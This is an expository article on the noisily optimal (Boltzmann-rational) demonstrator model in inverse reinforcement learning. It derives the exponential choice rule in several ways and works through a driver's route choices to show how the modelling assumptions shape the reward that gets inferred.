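# The noisily optimal demonstrator in inverse reinforcement learning

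## Inferring a reward from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, a numerical score for each thing that can happen, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify, and biologists have used it to study animals. Stuart Russell and others have also proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values, as Steinhardt and Evans note in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum.

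Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule for how a reward produces behaviour. Inference uses this rule in reverse, working from behaviour to reward. In the most common model, the *demonstrator* (the person or agent whose behaviour the observer records) is noisily optimal. This demonstrator favours better options but sometimes takes worse ones, and the probability of each option grows exponentially with its reward.

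### A driver choosing a route

Driving across a city is a convenient example, and one of the first that researchers studied on a large scale. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a series of choices. The *states* are the situations the agent can be in, in this case more than 300,000 road segments. The *actions* are the moves available, in this case about 900,000 transitions between segments at intersections. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. These probabilities are trivial on a road map, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left, but a helicopter pilot in gusty wind can't be sure which state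 an action will lead to. The sequence of states and actions from start to finish is a *trajectory*, or path.

The *reward function* is a numerical description of what the demonstrator wants. It scores each step, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of these scores. For drivers the scores are negative, because every segment uses up time, fuel and patience, and the penalties stop at the destination. Ziebart and colleagues described every path by 22 *feature counts*, totals such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of these counts. They therefore had to learn only 22 weights, rather than a separate number for each segment, and the same weights apply to trips to any destination.

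A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A driver's policy covers every junction in the city, including those the driver never reached, whereas a trajectory records one trip. When a task has no natural end, most formulations *discount* future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Route choice doesn't need discounting because every trip ends. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected total reward of taking that action and then following a stated policy. The Q-value of turning left at a junction therefore includes the rewards from the rest of the journey.

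The inverse problem is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) takes this wording from a 1998 paper by Russell. For the taxis, the GPS traces supply the behaviour and the map supplies the environment. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 under the name of inverse optimal control.

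### What goes wrong if the demonstrator is perfect

The simplest behavioural model assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Ng and Russell (2000) used this model in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found that the size of this set was a central difficulty. The set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because under that reward every route is equally good and whatever the driver did was optimal. Ng and Russell added heuristics to pick a reward from the set that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still needed extra conditions to keep their solver from returning a reward that is the same for every state and action.

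Mistakes cause a different kind of problem. For example, a driver might have three routes to work, while an observer considers two candidate reward functions.

| Route | Minutes | Left turns | Reward if only time matters | Reward if a left turn costs as much as a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 4 | −10 | −14 |
| Ring road | 11 | 1 | −11 | −12 |
| River road | 13 | 0 | −13 | −13 |

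Suppose the driver cares only about time. She takes the motorway nearly every day, but one morning she misses the slip road and takes the ring road instead. An observer who assumes she always drives optimally must give her true reward function a likelihood of zero, because an optimal driver who cares only about time never takes the ring road. Later trips cannot raise that likelihood, because the likelihoods of separate trips are multiplied together.

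If she ever takes the river road as well, both problems occur together. Let the reward be any weighted sum of minutes and left turns. For the motorway and the ring road both to be optimal, a minute must count three times as much against a route as a left turn. For the ring road and the river road to tie, a left turn must count twice as much as a minute. Only weights of zero satisfy both conditions, so her slightly inconsistent choices rule out every informative reward and leave only the one that makes all routes equally good.

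Ziebart and colleagues note that in real records, often no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The demonstrator may have erred, or the observer's model may leave out something she was responding to, such as a bakery on the ring road. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from a more formal analysis that the assumption of optimality tolerates essentially no departure from it.

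One way to allow for imperfect behaviour, used by Kim and colleagues, is to let the demonstrator fall short of the optimum by up to a specified amount and keep every reward under which she stays within that limit. A more common approach is to assign probabilities to her behaviour instead of treating it as either optimal or impossible.

### A probability that grows with reward

The *exponential model* states that

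P(trajectory) = exp(β × reward of the trajectory) / Z

where Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the available trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. The literature also calls such a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational, noisily rational or softmax. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. Ramachandran and Amir, who apply the formula to single actions and put the Q-value in place of the trajectory's reward, interpret it as the observer's degree of confidence that the demonstrator can pick good actions.

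The driver who cares only about time has rewards of −10 for the motorway, −11 for the ring road and −13 for the river road. With β = 1, we exponentiate these rewards. Only the ratios of the exponentials matter, so we can divide each by the largest to get 1, 0.368 and 0.050. Dividing these by their sum, 1.418, gives probabilities of about 71% for the motorway, 26% for the ring road and 4% for the river road (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). With β = 0, the rewards have no effect and each route has a probability of one third. With β = 3, the motorway gets about 95%, the ring road 5%, and the river road roughly one chance in ten thousand.

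The odds between two routes depend only on the difference between their rewards, so adding ten minutes of traffic to all three routes would not change them. The odds of choosing the worse route fall exponentially as that difference grows. At β = 1, a gap of one minute makes the better route about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one, and a gap of three minutes makes it about 20 times as likely. Small mistakes are therefore common and large ones are rare. Several arguments from different starting points lead to this exponential form.

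Under the exponential model, the all-zero reward no longer fits every pattern of behaviour, because it assigns each route a probability of one third. Suppose the driver takes the motorway seven times in ten trips and the ring road three times. At β = 1, the reward that counts only minutes makes this record about ninety times as probable as the zero reward does. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point, contrary to a common impression. It notes that a constant reward cannot always explain the data in the maximum entropy framework, which includes the exponential model, although it can under perfect optimality.

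Ramachandran and Amir used the model to infer rewards by treating each observed action as evidence and updating a probability distribution over reward functions. The update follows Bayes' rule, by which the new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds times the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each. For example, an observer might start with even odds between the two candidates in the table. Under the turn-averse candidate, in which the driver minds left turns, the probabilities at β = 1 are 9% for the motorway, 67% for the ring road and 24% for the river road. The observer then sees the driver take the ring road. That choice has a probability of only 26% under the time-only candidate, so the ratio is about 2.6 in favour of the turn-averse candidate, and the observer's belief in it rises from 50% to 72%.

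The next day she takes the motorway, to which the time-only candidate gave 71% and the turn-averse candidate 9%. Belief in the turn-averse candidate drops to about 25%. Neither trip rules out either candidate, whereas under strict optimality the two trips together would have ruled out both. How much each trip changes belief depends on β. At β = 3, the first ring-road trip alone would have raised belief in the turn-averse candidate from 50% to about 95%, and at β = 0 it would have left that belief at 50%.

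Besides the exponential, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward rather than exploring, and that her policy does not change over time. A newcomer trying out each road to see how long it takes violates both assumptions.

### Predicting a person and learning what the person wants

People use the fitted reward in two ways, which make different demands on the model. The first is to imitate or predict behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for this purpose, the inferred preferences need not match what the demonstrator really wants, as long as they help the imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward,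 even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, matching the expert's average feature counts is enough. For example, if the features are minutes driven and left turns, two drivers with the same totals for both earn the same reward whatever the weights.

Google's work on Maps belongs mostly to this first use. Google fitted rewards to users' trips on a road network of about 200 million states, using a hybrid method that applies the exponential model for a limited number of steps and assumes the single best route after that. In the worldwide test for driving, the fitted reward predicted the exact route on about 50% of trips, compared with about 43% for a baseline of travel time with hand-designed penalties. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 15.9%, and gives 24.1% for two-wheelers. The stated aim is to offer routes that reflect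 travellers' latent preferences, but these figures measure how often the predictions matched the routes people took. The trips also came from people with navigation switched on, some of whom may have just followed the app's suggestion. This hardly matters for predicting routes, but it makes the trips weaker evidence of what travellers want.

In the second use, the goal is to learn the reward itself, because somebody intends to act on it for the demonstrator's benefit. A *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and the demonstrator's actual behaviour, does more harm here. Suppose the driver avoids the motorway because she wrongly believes it is still closed for repairs. A reward function that includes a dislike of motorways will predict her commute very well, but a self-driving car that adopts it will keep taking her the slow way even once her false belief no longer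 matters.

Such errors are hard to detect from predictive accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A system that assumes the person loves boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A system that has the goal right but makes small errors about how the work leads to it may be less accurate, and a learning algorithm that rewards only accuracy will then prefer the wrong system. The two systems' predictions differ when circumstances change, for instance if somebody offers to do the boring task for the person. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, make the more general point that many rewards explain the same behaviour but may recommend different behaviour in a new environment. This matters because a large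 part of the reason for inferring a reward is to predict or guide behaviour in new environments, which a record of actions alone does not cover.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observed behaviour has no unique decomposition into a reward and a method of planning, so more data of the same kind does not reveal which reward a person has. A driver who takes the motorway every day may value her time and plan well. She may equally hate saving time and plan so badly that she always picks the worst route by her own standards, and both descriptions predict the same trips. Preferring the simpler description does not reliably select the true one either, so the observer has to assume something about how people's choices relate to their wants. The exponential model with a positive β is one such assumption, under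 which people err at random but are more likely to choose options with higher reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, object to treating errors as random. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes only noisy optimality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

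## Why the probability is exponential in reward

People could favour better options without the probability of each choice being exponential in its reward. For example, the probability of taking a route might fall linearly with its length or be inversely proportional to it. Physicists, psychologists and economists have derived the exponential from four different sets of premises, and only some of those premises concern the person choosing. The derivations below all treat a single choice from a fixed list of options, where one option can be a whole route.

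### Maximum entropy

Over ten trips, seven by motorway and three by ring road, the driver averages 10.3 minutes. An observer who keeps only that average can't recover how often the driver took each road, because taking the motorway 90% of the time and the river road 10% also averages 10.3 minutes, as do infinitely many mixtures of all three roads.

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the known averages. He called this distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". *Entropy*, H = −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely.

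Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to paths. Let p_i be the probability of path i, f_ik the count of feature k along it, and F_k the demonstrator's average count of that feature. The task is to maximise H while the averages match, Σ_i p_i f_ik = F_k, and the probabilities add up to one. The standard method combines the objective and the constraints in one expression, the Lagrangian, with a multiplier θ_k for each feature and a multiplier μ for the total:

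L = −Σ_i p_i log p_i + Σ_k θ_k (Σ_i p_i f_ik − F_k) + μ (Σ_i p_i − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p_i is zero:

−log p_i − 1 + Σ_k θ_k f_ik + μ = 0

Solving for p_i gives exp(Σ_k θ_k f_ik) × exp(μ − 1). The second factor is the same for every path and must make the probabilities sum to one, so it equals 1/Z. This is the exponential model with Σ_k θ_k f_ik in place of β × reward. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the definition of entropy, and the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the constraints on the averages.

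With minutes as the only feature, the multiplier for the driver has to be about −1.17, which corresponds to β = 1.17 if each minute has a reward of −1. The probabilities are then 74.5% for the motorway, 23.2% for the ring road and 2.3% for the river road. They differ from her actual record of 70%, 30% and 0% because the observer used only her average time. If the observer also matched her average of 3.1 left turns, the only distribution that fit would be her actual record. The formula can only approach that record as the weights on minutes and left turns grow without limit.

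The distribution therefore depends on what the observer matches. If the observer also matched the average of the squared minutes, the exponent would contain a squared term. The exponent is a weighted sum of feature counts only because the observer matched average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues justify this constraint with a result from Abbeel and Ng, which holds if the reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

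Beyond that proviso, the derivation assumes nothing about the driver, not even that she decides at random. She might follow a fixed schedule, taking the ring road on set days, and the observer would still arrive at the same probabilities. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, treats such probabilities as descriptions of a state of knowledge. In his worked example, X-ray measurements show that an impurity atom in a crystal is more likely to occupy certain sites. Matching the average measurement gives an exponential distribution over sites with a multiplier of 0.63, which clearly doesn't represent a preference of the atom. Reading the driver's multipliers as her preferences also requires a further assumption about her.

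### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from an axiom about how often people choose each option. In its usual form, it requires the odds of choosing x over y to be the same in every set of options that contains both, a property called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. For the driver at β = 1, the odds of taking the motorway over the ring road are about 2.7 to 1. If the council closes the river road, the axiom requires those odds to stay the same, so the probabilities become 73% and 27%.

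A formula follows in a few lines. Pick any option as a reference and give it a desirability of 1. Give every other option x a desirability v(x) equal to the odds of choosing x over the reference. By the axiom, the odds between any two options x and y are then v(x)/v(y) in every set A that contains them. The probabilities within A are therefore proportional to v, and since they add up to one,

P(x from A) = v(x) / Σ v(y), summing over every y in A.

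The argument needs every option to have some chance of being chosen, since otherwise some of the odds are undefined.

IRL requires a trajectory's desirability to be the exponential of its reward, which does not follow from Luce's rule alone. Any positive desirability v(x) can be written as exp(u(x)), with u called the utility, but that only changes the notation. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, introduce the exponential link to reward as a separate assumption when they build a robot's model of human behaviour from Luce's rule.

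Other choices of v also satisfy the axiom. If the desirability of a route is one divided by its travel time in minutes, the driver takes the motorway 37% of the time, the ring road 34% and the river road 29%. Ten extra minutes of traffic on every road would bring these probabilities closer together, whereas under the exponential rule they would stay the same.

The exponential form follows from requiring the odds between two options to depend only on their difference in reward. Let h(a) be the odds in favour of an option whose reward is higher by a. A difference of a + b can be split at an intermediate option, and the odds for the two steps multiply, so h(a + b) = h(a) × h(b). The only continuous functions with this property are h(a) = exp(βa). The requirement is strong, because it implies that a driver is as sensitive to saving one minute on a three-hour journey as on a ten-minute commute.

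The derivation assumes two regularities in the driver's choices but does not explain what produces them. According to *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015), Luce regarded the axiom as a natural benchmark, and Gérard Debreu objected within a year that it has implausible consequences when some options are duplicates of others. The axiom is also hard to check on real records, because the classical tests need choices from every possible set of options, or from every pair, and actual datasets typically have neither, according to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024). For example, a log of one person's commutes mostly covers one set of roads.

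### Reward plus a random error

Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option produces an impression that fluctuates from moment to moment, and that a person picks the option whose impression is strongest at the time. Economists call models of this kind *random utility* models. In the driver's case, the total for route i is its reward r_i plus a random error ε_i. She always takes the route with the largest total, so all the randomness in her choice comes from the errors.

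The exponential model follows if the errors are independent and each has a *Gumbel* distribution, also called the double exponential. The probability that such an error is below x is F(x) = exp(−exp(−βx)). The density is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side. Its standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 the driver's errors are typically a little over a minute.

Take two routes and let Δ = r_1 − r_2. Route 1 wins if ε_2 is smaller than ε_1 + Δ. When ε_1 has the value x, this happens with probability F(x + Δ). Averaging over all values of x, weighted by the density of ε_1, gives

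P(route 1) = ∫ β exp(−βx) × exp(−exp(−βx)) × exp(−exp(−βx) exp(−βΔ)) dx

Substituting s = exp(−βx) makes the integral elementary:

P(route 1) = ∫ exp(−s (1 + exp(−βΔ))) ds, from 0 to infinity, = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

With two routes, the probability of choosing route 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_1 − r_2))). Multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(βr_1) gives exp(βr_1) / (exp(βr_1) + exp(βr_2)). Each additional route i adds a term exp(−β(r_1 − r_i)) to the denominator of the first expression, which gives the exponential model for any number of routes.

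Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley. Yellott also shows that if the errors are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel reproduces Luce's axiom when people choose among three options as well as between pairs. For pairs alone, certain other distributions also work. The economist Daniel McFadden had published a proof of this uniqueness in 1974, and economists call the resulting model the multinomial logit.

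Matějka and McKay see no clear economic or psychological reason why errors should follow the Gumbel distribution. Yellott offers a partial one. Someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably be just as likely to end up with coffee if there were ten identical copies of each drink. Among models of Thurstone's kind, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this. The largest of ten independent Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by log(10)/β. All three drinks get the same shift, so the odds between them don't change. The argument does require a separate, independent error for each cup, which is a strange assumption when the cups are identical.

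Thurstone used normally distributed errors, which give the model called *probit*. Yellott reports that its predictions for pairs are nearly identical to those of Luce's axiom. The two differ more for large mistakes. If we scale the normal errors so that both models give the motorway a 73% chance against a road one minute slower, the exponential model gives a road five minutes slower about one chance in 150, and probit gives it about one in 1,000. An observer who assumes probit will therefore treat a five-minute detour as much stronger evidence that the driver cares about something besides time than one who assumes the exponential model would.

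The errors may also be correlated. A football match can slow both the motorway and the ring road but leave the river road clear. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and developed a probit model that allows such correlations. They noted that the logit's attraction was that it was simple to compute.

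The logit also requires errors to be the same size for every option, as Bierlaire's *Choice with multiple alternatives* explains, but they can differ. Suppose three routes are equally good on average, with normal errors that are far larger for one route than for the other two. The erratic route comes out best on about half of days, and each of the others on about a quarter. An observer who applies the exponential model with β = 1 would conclude that the driver prefers the erratic route by about 0.7 minutes, although she has no preference.

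The errors in this derivation have two interpretations, which assume different things about the driver. In Thurstone's interpretation, she misjudges the roads. But the errors can also stand for things she knows about and the observer doesn't, such as the bakery on the ring road, in which case the ring road was the best choice that morning. The probabilities are the same either way, but an assistant that overrides her ring-road trips helps her only if she was misjudging the roads.

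### When information is costly

A more recent group of derivations starts from the effort of choosing well. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a decision as a change from a default pattern of choice, p0, to a final pattern, p. They require the effort of narrowing down the options to depend only on probability, to add up over successive stages, and to be higher for less probable outcomes. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so narrowing four equally likely options to one takes twice as much effort as narrowing two to one. In their physical analogy, squeezing a gas molecule into a quarter of a box's volume takes twice as much work as squeezing it into half.

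The average cost of moving from p0 to p is then proportional to the *relative entropy* Σ p_i log(p_i / p0_i), which is zero if the person sticks to the default. The person maximises

Σ_i p_i r_i − (1/β) Σ_i p_i log(p_i / p0_i)

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to keep the total at one as before, gives

p_i = p0_i exp(βr_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_j p0_j exp(βr_j).

This is the exponential model with each option weighted by its default probability. When β = 0, the person follows the default. The weights cancel only if the default is uniform. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites this result to justify the unweighted model in IRL, on the condition that the agent starts out indifferent between its actions.

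Habits violate that condition. Suppose the driver defaults to the ring road on 80% of days and to each of the other roads on 10%. She still cares only about time, and β is still 1. She now takes the ring road 74% of the time, the motorway 25% and the river road 1%. An observer who assumes a uniform default would conclude that she prefers the ring road to the motorway by the equivalent of about 1.1 minutes.

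With a uniform default, the relative entropy equals a constant minus the ordinary entropy, so the driver's problem has the same mathematical form as Jaynes's. Ortega and Braun point out that an observer can arrive at the same solution by maximising entropy for a given average reward as a person can by maximising average reward under a limit on information processing.

The second reading requires a person to weigh reward against the effort of thinking. That is a harder problem than finding the best route, so someone with limited capacity shouldn't be able to solve it. Ortega and Braun reply that she instead considers options at random until her time runs out and takes the best one so far, with β corresponding to the number of options she considers. In the three-road example, if she thinks of a road at random three times and chooses the fastest one that came to mind, she takes the motorway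 70% of the time, the ring road 26% and the river road 4%. These figures are within a percentage point of the exponential model at β = 1.

The agreement is partly luck, though. If the river road took an hour, the exponential model would practically rule it out, but she would still take it the 4% of the time when it was the only road she thought of. Random search depends on the ranking of the options but not on the size of the gaps between them. Ortega and Braun prove that the two rules converge as the number of samples grows, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because with many samples both rules almost always pick the best option.

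Matějka and McKay's theory of *rational inattention* is about a person who doesn't know today's rewards and can pay to learn about them. She begins with beliefs about how likely each state of the roads is. She may then gather any information she likes, at a cost of λ for each unit by which she expects it to reduce the entropy of her beliefs. This cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions she has to ask. It never pays her to distinguish two situations in which she would take the same road, so the whole cost can be expressed through the link between the state of the roads and her choice. Maximising expected reward minus this cost gives

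P(i, given today's rewards) = P_i exp(r_i/λ) / Σ_j P_j exp(r_j/λ)

where P_i is how often she takes road i across all days. The rationality parameter is β = 1/λ, so cheaper information means a higher β. Ortega and Braun take the default as given, but here P_i is part of the solution and depends on what she expects. It is uniform if nothing distinguishes the options before she starts looking into them.

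For example, suppose the motorway is a minute faster than the ring road on nine days in ten, and three minutes slower on the tenth, when it is jammed. With λ = 1 and only these two roads, her best plan is to take the motorway on 89% of all days. She takes it on 96% of clear days and 28% of jammed ones, whereas the unweighted model at β = 1 predicts 73% and 5%. An observer using the unweighted model could fit her choices on both kinds of day exactly by assuming a liking for motorways, worth about two minutes, that she does not have.

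The exponential form also depends on measuring the information cost by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for given prior beliefs, other measures of information cost can reproduce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive errors, so costly attention alone does not imply an exponential.

### What would count against each derivation

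| Derivation | Is it a claim about the driver's mind? | What β measures | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | No | How far the known averages move the observer's estimate away from uniform | None, as a statement of ignorance; poor predictions suggest a missing feature |
| Luce's axiom with exponential desirability | No, only about how often she chooses each road | How fast desirability grows with reward | Odds between two roads that change when a third opens, or when every road gets slower by the same amount |
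| Random utility with Gumbel errors | Yes, if the errors are her misjudgements | How small the errors are | Errors that are correlated, or larger for some roads than for others |
| Costly information | Yes | How cheap it is to find out or work out which road is best | Mistakes that continue when the information is free and easy to use |

A record of one driver choosing among the same roads under the same conditions is not enough to distinguish between these accounts. It isn't even enough to determine β, because the data determine only the product of this scale parameter and the reward weights, as Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model*. Analysts can also use, or misuse, the formula, known as the multinomial logit, without reference to a theory of choice, as McFadden (1976) remarked in *Quantal Choice Analysis*.

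Changing the circumstances, for example by adding a road, is more informative. Under any random utility model with stable errors, a new road can only reduce trips on the existing ones, because it sometimes has the largest total and never increases theirs. Matějka and McKay show that under rational inattention a new option can make an existing one *more* likely to be chosen. If the new road is excellent on some days, it may be worth checking the traffic, and the driver may then choose an old road they used to ignore. Observing this would count against both Gumbel errors and Luce's axiom.

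Changing what the driver expects also tests whether the inferred taste for motorways is real, because a real taste would not reverse when roadworks become more common. If roadworks jam the motorway every other day instead of one day in ten, the rationally inattentive driver takes it on only 24% of days. The unweighted model would then infer a *dislike* of motorways worth about 1.2 minutes, where before it inferred a liking worth two.

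The observer could also give her live travel times for every road. If her detours came from misjudged times or the effort of checking them, they should mostly stop. If she keeps taking the ring road on the same mornings as before, she more likely wants something there that the reward function leaves out.

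## Noise over whole paths, single actions and uncertain outcomes

A driver crossing a city makes dozens of decisions, and "exponentially more likely" can describe her choice of the whole route or of each turn. In the first case, she picks a complete route before she sets off, with a probability that grows exponentially with the route's reward. In the second, she picks each turn in the same way when she reaches the junction. These two assumptions give different predictions even with the same road map, reward function and β. Chance events, such as a level crossing that may be closed, require a third version. The examples below use β = 1 except where they vary it.

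### Choosing a complete route

The *path-level model*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the exponential formula to entire trajectories:

P(path) = exp(β × R(path)) / Z

where R(path) is the path's total reward and Z is the partition function. The formula also determines how likely the driver is to make each turn. The probability of a turn is proportional to the sum of exp(β × remaining reward) over all the routes that begin with it. Every extra route therefore makes the turn that leads to it more likely, even if the route is a poor one.

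The sum Z has to be finite, which isn't guaranteed on a map with loops. Suppose three different one-minute loops around the block all bring the driver back to the same junction. She can drive n loops in 3^n different ways, each with a weight of exp(−n). The total weight of the n-loop detours grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, with each extra loop, so the sum is infinite even though every loop wastes her time. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this can happen even when every state has a negative reward, but that the reward weights that best fit a set of finished trips always give a finite sum. For the taxi data, they compared each trip only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which made the computation faster and limited the number of loops.

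### Choosing one turn at a time

The *action-level model* applies the exponential to each action separately:

P(action a in state s) = exp(β × Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q\*(s, b))

Q\*(s, a) is the Q-value of taking action a and acting optimally from then on. Ramachandran and Amir used this version for Bayesian IRL, and Skalse and Abate use the name "Boltzmann-rational" specifically for it. A driver who fits this model may take a wrong turn at any junction, but she values her options as if she will make no mistakes afterward.

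Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two models with three equally good paths from A to B. Path 3 separates from the others at A, while paths 1 and 2 share a stretch of road before they divide. The path-level model gives each path a probability of one third. Under the action-level model, the driver takes path 3 half the time, because her two actions at A have the same Q-value. Her other trips divide equally at the later junction, so paths 1 and 2 each have a probability of one quarter. If all three paths separate at B, a driver returning from B to A would choose among them at once and take each a third of the time.

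This effect is called *label bias*, a term from research on statistical models that label sequences, such as the words of a sentence. The action-level model divides probability among the alternatives at each junction along a path, without weighing them against paths that branched off earlier. Paths with few junctions therefore get more probability than equally good paths with many.

Label bias can make the worst path the most likely one. If path 3 takes half a minute longer than the other two, the action-level model gives it a probability of 38%, against 31% each for paths 1 and 2. The path-level model gives path 3 a probability of 23% and the others 38% each. The choice of model also affects the inferred reward. If a driver uses the three paths equally often, an observer who assumes the action-level model will conclude that path 3 is about 0.7 minutes worse than the others.

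On real roads the two models predicted similar most likely routes. Ziebart and colleagues tested both on 7,403 held-out taxi trips. The path-level model's most likely route overlapped with the actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4%. The models differed more in the probabilities they assigned to the actual routes. The average log probability was −6.85 for the path-level model and −7.91 for the action-level model, which makes a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable under the path-level model. Part of that gap may come from the restricted class of routes, because each route gets more probability when there are fewer of them.

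### When the outcome depends on luck

On a road map, a given turn always leads to the same road, but some choices have uncertain outcomes. Suppose the driver can choose between a safe road, which saves her one minute, and a road with a level crossing, which saves her three minutes if the barrier is up and adds three if it is down. Both are equally likely, and she can't see the barrier until she gets there. If the reward is the number of minutes saved, the safe road has a reward of 1, and the crossing road has a reward of 3 or −3, with an average of 0.

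In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues extended the path-level model to such cases by multiplying each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along it:

P(path) ≈ exp(β × R(path)) × (product of the transition probabilities) / Z

The safe road has a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. The crossing road's weight is the sum of ½ exp(3) = 10.043, for when the barrier is up, and ½ exp(−3) = 0.025, for when it is down. The driver therefore takes the crossing road with probability 10.07 / 12.79, or about 79%, although it is worse on average. This happens because the formula averages the exponentials of the rewards, and the best outcome contributes most of that average.

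This distribution greatly overstates how often the barrier is up. Trips over the crossing with the barrier up make up 78.5% of the distribution, and trips with it down make up 0.2%, so the barrier is up on 99.8% of the trips that use the crossing. In reality it is up half the time, so no way of choosing roads could produce these proportions.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the error arises because the formula lets the agent choose a lucky outcome, with a penalty of minus the logarithm of its probability. For a 50% chance the penalty is only log 2, or 0.69, so the crossing road is worth about 3 − 0.69 = 2.31 to her. The size of the possible loss hardly matters. If a closed barrier delayed her by 100 minutes, under the formula she would still take the crossing road 79% of the time. Gleave and Toyer give a similar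 example in which an agent can reach a goal by a safe path or try a shortcut that has a 50% chance of a reward of −100. With enough discounting of future rewards, the path-level formula favours the shortcut.

Increasing β makes the problem worse. At β = 3, when the driver should be choosing more carefully, the formula gives the crossing road a probability of 99.5%.

The formula rests on an approximation that fails in this example. Ziebart and colleagues first supposed that the outcome of every action is settled in advance. They applied the path-level model for a world without chance to each set of outcomes, then averaged over the sets. The driver would take the crossing road 88% of the time with the barrier up and 2% with it down, so the average is 45%. This is already too high for a driver who can't see the barrier, because the calculation lets her choice depend on the barrier's position.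 To make the calculation tractable, they also assumed that the partition function is the same for every set of outcomes. In this example it is 22.8 with the barrier up and 2.8 with it down, and treating the two values as equal raises the probability of taking the crossing road from 45% to 79%.

They did state the assumption that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and the approximation is good for small gambles. If the crossing could save or add only 0.3 minutes, the formula would overvalue it by about 0.04 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes when three minutes are at stake.

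Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the 2008 derivation heuristic and derive the same formula exactly from a different starting point. Of all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's average feature counts, they choose the one closest in relative entropy to the distribution that the environment's dynamics produce on their own. The optimism and the 99.8% figure both remain, because the minimisation can change how often the barrier is up as well as how often the driver goes that way.

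An observer who uses the formula will mistake ordinary caution for a preference for the safe road. Suppose the driver takes the crossing road on 27% of days. To fit this without changing the rewards for the crossing, the observer would have to raise the safe road's reward from 1 to 3.3, as if the driver liked something about that road as much as saving another 2.3 minutes.

### Averaging over luck before exponentiating

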